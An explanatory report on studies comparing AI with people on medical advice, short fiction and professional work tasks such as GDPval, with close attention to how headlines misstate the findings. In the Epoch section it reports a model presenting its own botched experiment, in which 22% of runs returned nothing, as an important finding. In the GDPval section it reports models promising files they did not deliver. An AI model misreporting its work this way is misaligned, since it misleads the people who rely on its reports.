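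A third headline, Healthcare Economist's *AI outperforms physicians in answering patient's questions* (2023), introduced an article that said patients prefer AI to physicians. The study had asked health professionals, not patients, but the article's claim was a reasonable guess. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* later repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's replies higher for quality and empathy, and said they liked and trusted those replies more.

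That replication also helps explain the empathy ratings. The researchers coded the content of the replies and found that the chatbot's offered more validation, more praise for seeking help and more emotional and medical information, and seemed less hurried. Readers were therefore responding to real differences in the text, but they also rated a reply as more empathetic if they believed a physician had written it. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician.

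### When inaccurate advice reads well

Readers' preferences would be a fair guide to accuracy if readers could reliably spot bad medical advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 300 members of the public to test whether people can do this. Their paper, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

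The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI reply was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. By the researchers' scoring rule, 56% of the AI replies had high accuracy and 44% low. In the second experiment, 96 people imagined that they were the patient and each read ten replies, a mix of doctors' and AI replies, without knowing who had written them. They rated each reply separately rather than comparing replies in pairs.

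| Readers' average ratings | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judging the reply valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy AI replies scored slightly above the doctors' replies on every row, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. People seem to have trusted the low-accuracy AI replies about as much as the doctors' replies. Length doesn't explain this, because all three kinds of reply averaged between 40 and 47 words.

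A reply could be labeled "low accuracy" without any physician calling it inaccurate, because three answers of "maybe" and one "yes" were enough. The physicians who sorted the replies also knew that AI had written them. When other physicians later judged the AI replies and the doctors' replies without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source marked the AI replies down. Some of the low-accuracy replies may therefore have been better than their label, and some of the doctors' replies may have been wrong. The study is still good evidence that a high trust rating doesn't show that a medical answer is accurate, since people gave high ratings to replies that several physicians had doubts about.

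Digital Health Insights headlined a 2025 article *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors*, adding "even when it's wrong". The study's participants were not patients with the complaints described, and only the accurate AI replies had a statistically reliable lead over the doctors' replies. Participants also reported only what they thought they would do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, notes that research on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice rests largely on such intentions, with little observation of what they actually do.

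### From accurate advice to a good decision

In October 2026, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, the American Medical Association and five specialist societies objected to claims that AI is better informed than doctors (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). Those claims are about accuracy, and the evidence in AI's favour is now much stronger than the Reddit study. According to Revell (2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), Microsoft's newest diagnostic tool, which works through a case step by step as a panel of specialists might, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A study in *Science* found that an AI model outperformed physicians in several tests of clinical reasoning. Peter Brodeur, one of its authors, told Digital Health Insights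 (2026) that "in no way" were they saying AI was ready to replace physicians, and that the next step was to test it on patients as they arrive.

An accurate model can still fail to help the person using it. In an Oxford-led randomised study, Bean and colleagues gave members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. A model tested alone receives a complete, well-written case, but a worried person has to work out which symptoms to mention and then recognise the right suggestion in the reply.

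Training in medicine should make both of those steps easier, and several trials have found that it does. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without an AI model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, of a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of those without it. In *Better Together*, Mitchell (2025) describes a trial of 92 physicians in which those with access to a chatbot performed better on several patient-care tasks and spent more time on each case. But the review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a trial with 50 participants in which GPT-4 did not significantly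 improve diagnostic reasoning over the usual reference sources.

How much doctors gain from AI depends on what they do when it is wrong. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. They rated AI advice on a case as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. This study goes a step beyond the Reddit one because adopting a recommendation is a decision. But equal adoption is a good outcome only if the AI's advice is about as reliable as the specialist's.

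*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in an AI's suggestions. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. Those who saw errors in three of their six cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw only accurate suggestions.

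*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* examined errors the AI made on its own. Its suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and in 29 of those 51 (57%) the physician gave the same wrong diagnosis. Blind trust doesn't explain all of these matches, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead doctors too. The researchers also ran the AI silently in consultations where physicians couldn't see its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of those consultations, and the physicians made the same mistake in 19 of the 47 (40%). The difference between 57% and 40% could be due to chance.

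In real consultations, the AI's advice may go unread. Medical Economics (2025) reported on a study of 461 virtual visits in which the AI and the treating physician fully agreed 57% of the time. Where they differed, reviewers rated the AI's recommendation higher twice as often as the physician's. But the researchers didn't know which physicians had looked at the AI's recommendations, so the ratings show how good the advice was but not whether it changed anyone's care.

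Even sound advice can have costs that a reader doesn't notice. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Cheng (2026) found that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals AI models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Some of the extra tests might catch a disease that a physician would miss. But a judge comparing two care plans on a screen doesn't pay for the tests or undergo them, and may well prefer the more thorough plan.

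### What happened to patients in Kenya

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, examined whether AI advice to clinicians affected patients' health. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool reads the notes as the officer types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the officer must read a warning before continuing.

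*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 patient visits. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample without knowing whether the clinician had used the AI tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Every clinician in that group who answered a survey said the tool had improved the care they gave. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients, so this was weak evidence for or against a benefit to their health. iAfrica presented the study as evidence that AI can improve "health outcomes", although the clear improvement was in physicians' assessments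 of the notes.

A later randomised trial used patients' health as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts again preferred the AI group's work. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that AI improved patients' health, though a modest benefit remains possible.

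Better-rated decisions may have made so little difference for several reasons. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement in two weeks. The officers also fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, although experts who reviewed 1,000 red warnings rated 92% of the advice in them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. And some of the improvement may have been in the notes more than in the care. The researchers found no reliable difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or diagnosed and treated high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

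Patients' satisfaction ratings did not show the improvement that the experts saw. Among the 826 patients who completed a satisfaction survey, the median score was 4 in both groups. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reported decisions and outcomes separately. Its title claimed better decisions, and the line below it said that patient outcomes had not differed significantly.

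The researchers' best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The AI model cost about four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If the best estimate is right, each failure avoided costs about $8 in model fees, which would be a bargain for almost any health system. Finding out whether the estimate is right would take a larger trial.

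## Readers who preferred AI stories until they were told who wrote them

Enjoyment is much of the point of a short story, so readers' opinions should be a better measure of fiction than of medical advice, where approval stands in for something else, such as accuracy or recovery. But readers' opinions of a story also depend on who they think wrote it.

In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, August 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found that their 1,682 readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher than stories by people. Readers also rated a story higher when the researchers told them that a person had written it. The researchers told all the readers who had supposedly written a story before they rated it, so no reader changed their mind after finding out. Some news reports merged the two findings and wrongly said that readers liked AI fiction until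 they learned who wrote it.

### Six stories and 1,682 readers

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, a report on a Russian technology site, Darth Sahara (2026) wrote that the researchers took three human stories from literary magazines and collections and paired each with one by ChatGPT. Each participant read one story, was told (truly or falsely) that a human or ChatGPT had written it, and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reported that everyone read six stories, but six was the total used in the experiment.

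Readers in this experiment rated stories and never chose between two, so we can't tell from a higher average rating how many people would prefer the AI story. Il Foglio put ChatGPT's lead at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers used a seven-point scale, the human stories averaged 4.5, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.35. A 6% lead would then be 0.27 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of an AI story would give a higher rating than a random reader of a human story about 56% of the time. A lead of this size can therefore reflect a much weaker preference than the three-to-one result in the law study.

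Reports of the experiment name the AI writer only as ChatGPT, a product that has run on many different models since 2022. An earlier preprint described the same experiment with 1,498 readers, so the stories may well be much older than the August headlines, and current models may write better ones.

The small number of stories is a more serious limit than the age of the model. If ChatGPT and the human writers were equally good, and each of the three pairings were a coin toss, ChatGPT would still win all three one time in eight. Recruiting another 10,000 readers would make the ratings of these six stories more precise but add almost no information about other stories. This problem is common in this kind of research. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, had 20 people compare two stories by ChatGPT-4o with one by Alberto Moravia.

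Appel, Malecki and colleagues used far more texts, 100 stories by students and 100 by ChatGPT, and assigned each of 380 readers one story. Readers found the two groups equally novel and entertaining, but ChatGPT's stories were worse at drawing them into the world of the story. ChatGPT thus did worse against students than it had against authors from literary magazines. The two studies differed in their prompts and readers, and perhaps in the model. But magazine editors may also choose stories for ambiguity or an unusual structure, which someone reading quickly for a survey may not enjoy. More distinguished human texts are therefore not always harder to beat, and the choice of texts can matter as much as the three-minute limit did for the law professors.

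### Blind and labelled ratings

Sears and Weisberg's design allows two comparisons that are easy to confuse. One holds the label constant and asks which text readers rate higher. The other uses only truthful labels and asks which story readers rate higher when they know who wrote it. Here is an invented example on a seven-point scale:

| | Told a person wrote it | Told ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
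| ChatGPT's story | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Human author's story | 4.6 | 4.4 |

ChatGPT's story leads by 0.3 in both columns, and the human label adds 0.2 in both rows. With truthful labels, ChatGPT's story still leads, 4.7 to 4.6. If the human label added 0.4 instead, the scores in the left column would be 5.1 and 4.8, and the human author's story would lead 4.8 to 4.7 with truthful labels.

In both versions, ChatGPT's story has the higher average, a human label raises scores, and ChatGPT's story scores highest when labeled as human-written. Most news reports repeated these three findings, but the findings don't show which story scores higher when both are labeled truthfully. A publisher considering selling openly AI-written fiction would need to know that. Someone who wants to know how well ChatGPT can write would need to compare texts under the same label.

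Even in a blind test, readers may guess who wrote a story. In two further experiments, Sears and Weisberg had people read both kinds of story and guess who wrote each. In the first, with 424 readers, 39.93% of guesses were right, according to Darth Sahara. In the second, with 481 readers, 51.97% were right, which is about chance. Readers in the first experiment did well below chance, so they must have noticed some difference between the stories and misinterpreted it, taking ChatGPT's story for the human one more often than not. If readers in a blind test do the same, they also give the AI story the extra credit they would give a human author.

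PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite* describes an informal blind test that novelist Mark Lawrence ran in August 2025. Visitors to his blog rated eight fantasy stories of about 350 words each, some by AI and some by established fantasy authors. The AI stories scored higher on average, and one of them came first. Lawrence (2025) warned that the test wasn't scientifically rigorous, and eight very short stories are a small sample. But many of the voters probably read fantasy by choice, which makes them more relevant judges of the genre than a general panel.

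### Is the effect of a label a prejudice?

The effect of labels is much better established than ChatGPT's lead. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which an AI label lowered ratings across styles and genres. The researchers tried to reduce the effect and found this difficult, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. There are exceptions, though. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that telling readers an AI had written a story made them less absorbed in contemporary fiction but not in science fiction.

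One view is that the label prejudices readers, and a blind test removes that prejudice. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin of Princeton. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in dozens of styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. They then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of two texts better captured a given style, sometimes swapping the author labels. According to Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), both people and models judged the same text differently depending on its supposed author. Whether a passage reads like an official letter doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the difference is hard to explain as anything but bias.

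The other view is that authorship is part of what readers value. Haverals and Martin's own paper, *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), cites an experiment that gives this view some support. Readers found the same metaphors more meaningful, and interpreted them more richly, when they believed a famous poet had written them rather than a computer program. Readers use what they know about an author to work out what a text means. Someone reading a story about a child's death may care a great deal whether the writer has ever grieved, much as a viewer may care whether a war photograph is real, and a blind test leaves that information out.

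If readers value human authorship for its own sake, we might expect them to pay for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and told half of their 654 participants that Brown had written it. The participants who knew that AI wrote it rated it lower, but they spent as long reading it as the others and were willing to give up as much money and effort to finish it. This suggests that the lower ratings partly reflected participants' opinions about AI in general. However, this is a weak test of loyalty to human writers, because a person may pay to find out how a story ends and never buy another book by the same author.

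Sales might be a better guide. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* summarises a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than the others. But people who generate books quickly may also spend less on editing, covers and promotion, so readers' feelings about AI may not explain the gap.

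Both views are probably right about different questions. The label should make no difference to a judgment of how well a text imitates a style. But when readers rate how much a story is worth to them, there is no good reason to treat the blind rating as the true one and the labelled rating as a distortion.

### Experts and ordinary readers

The choice of readers can reverse a result even when the texts stay the same. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expert and ordinary readers compare pairs of passages, one by a person and one by AI. When the AI worked from simple instructions, the experts favoured the human writing but many ordinary readers preferred the AI's, according to the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026).

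Suppose experts choose the AI text 30% of the time and ordinary readers choose it 60%. On a mixed panel, the AI would win if fewer than a third of the judges were experts and lose if more were. A headline writer who left out who the judges were could truthfully report either result.

Experts may notice clichés that people who read less fiction don't recognise, and they are better judges of originality. But they have also absorbed the tastes of their profession, and ordinary readers' preferences are a better guide to what they will enjoy.

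Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained the AI on authors' own books. After that, even the experts often preferred its writing, for both style and quality. Their earlier verdict therefore applied only to AI working from simple instructions and didn't establish a limit on what AI can write.

A 2024 study of poetry by Porter and Machery had already found that non-experts preferred AI-generated poems to those of famous poets. One reason may be that the AI poems were easier to understand. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, one participant complained that lines by T. S. Eliot made no sense and couldn't have come from someone with feelings. Dorothea Lasky, the only living poet in the study, was untroubled by the result and said she didn't care who wrote the poems people had enjoyed.

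*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared how human and AI stories are built, setting aside word choice and sentence structure. Across more than 50,000 AI stories, it found that AI tends to over-explain its themes and keep to one tidy plot, while human stories have more moral ambiguity and more complex timelines. A tidy plot with a clear message may appeal to someone who reads a single story for a survey. It could become tiresome by the tenth story, but an experiment can't detect that if each person reads only one.

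404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* exaggerated this study's findings against AI fiction as much as other outlets exaggerated Sears and Weisberg's in its favour. The researchers 404 Media covered found patterns that distinguish AI fiction, but a story can be easy to recognise without being bad.

### "People prefer AI authors"

Readers in Sears and Weisberg's study gave higher ratings to the texts ChatGPT had written, but they preferred to think that the author was human. Talker News' *Did a robot write that?* (2026) continued its headline with "Study suggests people prefer AI authors", which is close to backwards. Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) described the results better, but "simply" presents a modest difference between six short texts as a general fact about storytelling.

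Other outlets got the design wrong. 24 Канал's *Не такая уж ерунда* (2026) called the experiment a blind test, and Darth Sahara's headline added that ChatGPT won only while readers didn't know the author, although the article described the labels correctly. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported that only four in ten participants could identify the AI stories, which was true of the first guessing experiment but not the second. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* was more accurate because it named the measure. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) suggested only that we "might be pretty happy" with AI prose.

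Sears and Weisberg showed that ChatGPT can produce short stories that a broad panel of adults rates at least as highly as some published ones. That is a substantial achievement, and it contradicts the common assumption that only people can write fiction others enjoy. According to Darth Sahara, Sears and Weisberg did not claim to have compared literary skill, originality or the ability to write longer works.

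Researchers would need perhaps a hundred or more human stories to support a claim about short stories in general, and they would need to draw them at random from a stated source, such as everything a group of magazines published in one year. They would also need a fixed rule for producing the AI stories, so that nobody could pick the best of twenty attempts. Some readers should see the stories without labels, and others should see labels that correctly state whether a person or an AI wrote each one. The researchers should report results separately for people who regularly read that kind of fiction.

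A claim about literature would take longer to test, because people value novels partly for qualities they can't judge in a few minutes of reading. Readers would have to read whole books by several authors and several AI systems, then say months later which ones they remembered, recommended or wanted to read again.

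## GDPval: AI work compared with professionals' work

Office work is easier to judge than fiction in one respect, since a budget has to add up and a price quote has to use the right prices. But two good reports on the same subject can look very different, so evaluators often rely on preferences here too. The best-known example is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Professionals compared AI models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The best model won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for a newer model.

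### The tasks

GDPval is named after gross domestic product. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages, as long as at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and private detectives, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of these, five for each occupation, and the paper's human comparisons use that public set.

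Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the work an expert produced in response. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reproduces several of these tasks. In one, an auditor receives a spreadsheet of a bank's financial-crime risk figures and has to calculate a sample size, work out how each figure changed between two quarters, and use a list of rules to choose rows to test. Another request is for a portable in-ear monitoring system for two touring singers, with a wiring diagram and a budget of $3,000. The public tasks would take a professional from half an hour to 100 hours, with a median of five hours.

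### How the experts compared the work

Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work, with ties allowed. According to a 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* by the same team, graders were instructed to "indicate which output they prefer" and justify their choice in writing.

That instruction leaves a lot to the grader's judgment. One accountant might choose the report that a client could use immediately, and another might choose the one that looks more professional. In a review for the research group Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that little is known about how OpenAI encouraged graders to think like a paying customer and look beyond superficial features. However, the graders spent over an hour on each comparison on average, whereas the law professors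 in trial runs took about 45 seconds.

Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The graders may sometimes have guessed which work came from AI, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Two graders who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Graders choosing at random, with 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses, would score 52%. So the graders shared some idea of good work, but they often disagreed. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from an expert's.

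### Why models won and lost

The written justifications make GDPval more informative than a bare vote. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked first at launch, did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't provide it, or ignored the data they had been given.

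GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a longer prompt telling it to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

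Formatting is part of the quality of a work document, since an employer would send back a slide with half its text missing. But polish can also make a wrong number easier to miss, just as attractive formatting can make a chatbot's weak answer look better than it is. The Decoder (2025) noted that Claude Opus 4.1 achieved a fairly high overall score but remained far behind humans on plain text tasks, where layout matters less.

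Patwardhan and colleagues also asked a new group of experts how bad GPT-5's losses were. The experts rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic. They rated about 3% of all the losses as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud would be. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work. They considered the remaining half or so usable but not as good as the human's work.

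GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic losses made up at most about 2% of all its comparisons. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the work.

### Wins, ties and the headline number

GDPval's headline number is usually wins plus ties, the share of comparisons the model did not lose. This is legitimate, since an employer may not care whether a model's report is better than an employee's or just as good. But people easily mistake it for a win rate, and counting ties for either side, the model or the professionals, raises that side's score.

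If a model wins 40% of comparisons with experts, ties 20% and loses 40%, its maker can truthfully report that the model's work was as good as or better than the experts' 60% of the time. The experts' work was also as good as or better than the model's 60% of the time. The two figures add up to 120% because both include the ties.

Because the score adds ties to wins, two evenly matched sides both score above 50% if there are any ties. If 20% of comparisons are ties and the sides split the rest evenly, each scores 60%. The 2026 poster describes several models as above "the 50% parity line", but a model can score above 50% and still lose more often than it wins. For example, a model with 35% wins, 20% ties and 45% losses would score 55%.

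Brand and Burnham give separate figures for two versions of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The table also gives the same measure for the experts.

| Model | Model's wins | Ties | Model's wins plus ties | Experts' wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | – | 47.6% | at least 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 71% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 84.9% | at least 15.1% |

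The two versions of GPT-5.2 had similar rates of wins plus ties, at 71% and 74%, but the Pro version won outright ten percentage points more often. Both clearly beat the experts overall, but the experts matched or beat the non-Pro version in half of the comparisons. A headline reporting that result would also have been accurate.

The poster's top score of roughly 74% matches GPT-5.2 Pro's. The 84.9% is GPT-5.5's score in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which labels it "wins or ties" and also lists 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard version, but the gap equals about six of the 220 tasks and may well be chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a later model, lists results on several other tests of professional work but none on GDPval.

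In the original paper, Patwardhan and colleagues gave Claude's score as 47.6%, then immediately wrote that models had matched or outperformed the experts in "just over half the tasks". That figure is just under half, though they may have been counting in some other way. The public GDPval leaderboard gives both a win rate and wins plus ties, while Epoch AI charts the win rate by default, so readers can find two very different scores for the same model without either site having made a mistake.

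### Why 70% of comparisons is not 70% of jobs

If a model won or tied 70% of its comparisons on GDPval, that would not mean AI can do 70% of jobs, or 70% of the work in each job.

GDPval includes only job tasks that can be given in a prompt and completed by producing a file. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and tasks that depend on personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. The nursing tasks, for example, involve documents but no contact with patients. By the researchers' count, the public set covers 208 of the 1,470 tasks in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do at work, or about 14%.

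The score isn't a share of working time either, because a half-hour task counts as much as a 100-hour one. If an analyst spends a week on three one-hour memos and a 17-hour financial model, an AI that matches the analyst only on the memos scores 75%, although the memos took just three of the 20 hours. This matters for GDPval because models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

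The tasks are also unusually clear, whereas in real work, finding out what the client wants can take much of the effort. Graders described 89% of the public tasks as well specified, and each prompt contained the context a model needed. When the researchers shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models also had only one attempt at each task and could not ask questions or respond to comments on a draft.

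Finally, a 70% score doesn't mean that a company can leave the model unsupervised 70% of the time. The same score could come from a model that always matches the experts on 70% of tasks and never on the rest, or from one that has a 70% chance of matching them on every task. A company could learn which tasks to hand over to the first model, but someone would have to check all of the second model's work.

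### Ninety times faster, or 12% faster

Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed tasks about 90 times faster than the experts and at about 1/474 of the cost. Those figures assume that nobody reads the result before using it. The paper also calculates the savings when an expert reads it first, and they are much smaller.

In this calculation, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task alone. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and an expert then spends 109 minutes reviewing its work. If the work isn't good enough, the expert does the whole task from scratch. The researchers used GPT-5's win rate of 39% as the chance that the work is good enough:

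expected time = 4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 = about 360 minutes

This is 1.12 times as fast as working alone, a saving of about 44 minutes. If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 to try again until the work is good enough, the estimated speed rises to 1.39 times that of working alone, and the estimated cost falls by a factor of 1.63. The older GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%, and using it would have made the experts slower.

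By the same formula, a model that never lost would still need about 113 minutes per task, including the review, so it would be only 3.6 times as fast as the expert. Most of the 90-fold speed advantage is available only to people willing to use work they haven't checked.

The calculation leaves out several things that would favour AI. People's work often needs review too, and an expert can correct a flawed draft without starting again. About half of the GPT-5 outputs that lost the comparison were still usable. The 109-minute figure may also be too high, because it comes from graders who had at least two pieces of work to read.

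But the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the reviewer catches every piece of bad work. The graders could compare the model's version with a human expert's, which makes a missing section or a wrong total easier to notice. An employee checking an AI's draft wouldn't have an expert's version, because they would be using the AI to avoid producing one.

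### Better than an expert's work, or good enough to use

GDPval uses a relative standard, which compares one piece of work with another. An absolute standard, which measures whether the work is good enough for its purpose, can give a different result. If an AI's tax return has two errors and an accountant's has three, the AI may win, but the client shouldn't file either return. If both returns are correct and the accountant's has clearer notes, the AI loses even though its return is usable.

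The ratings of GPT-5's losses show that the second situation was common. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report the same check for its wins, so it isn't clear how much of its winning work an employer would have accepted.

Epoch AI has tested AI models against an absolute standard on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on what its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff had a list of requirements for each task, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

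A score of 65% on this scale doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the work, because the requirements they missed may be the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. A reader who saw only the write-up might well have found it convincing.

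*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models in November. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. Models with similar scores on such an index can therefore differ a great deal in how much correction their work needs.

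These results are a useful counterweight to GDPval, but they also have limits. Epoch is one small research organisation, and it chose both the tasks and the requirements. Hong and colleagues wrote that a human's work with the same faults would be "rejected or revised", and revision is a normal part of office work. In October, they removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks that AI has mastered, zero passes is weak evidence of how much of the original work AI can do. In the November test, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, which would be good enough for many buyers.

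### Other tests of valuable work

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with two other benchmarks based on paid work. APEX-Agents, from Mercor, has tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The model has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files, and an AI judge checks the result against a list of facts. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers completed for real clients, mostly in visual and multimedia work. Human evaluators, who are instructed to think like a reasonable client, decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the freelancer's.

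| | Tasks | Average human time | Top score, February 2026 | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours | 74% (wins plus ties) | 84.9% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours | 30% | 75.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 29 hours | 4% | 15.8% |

The later APEX-Agents score comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor has revised the benchmark since February, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The Remote Labor Index score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026), which reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

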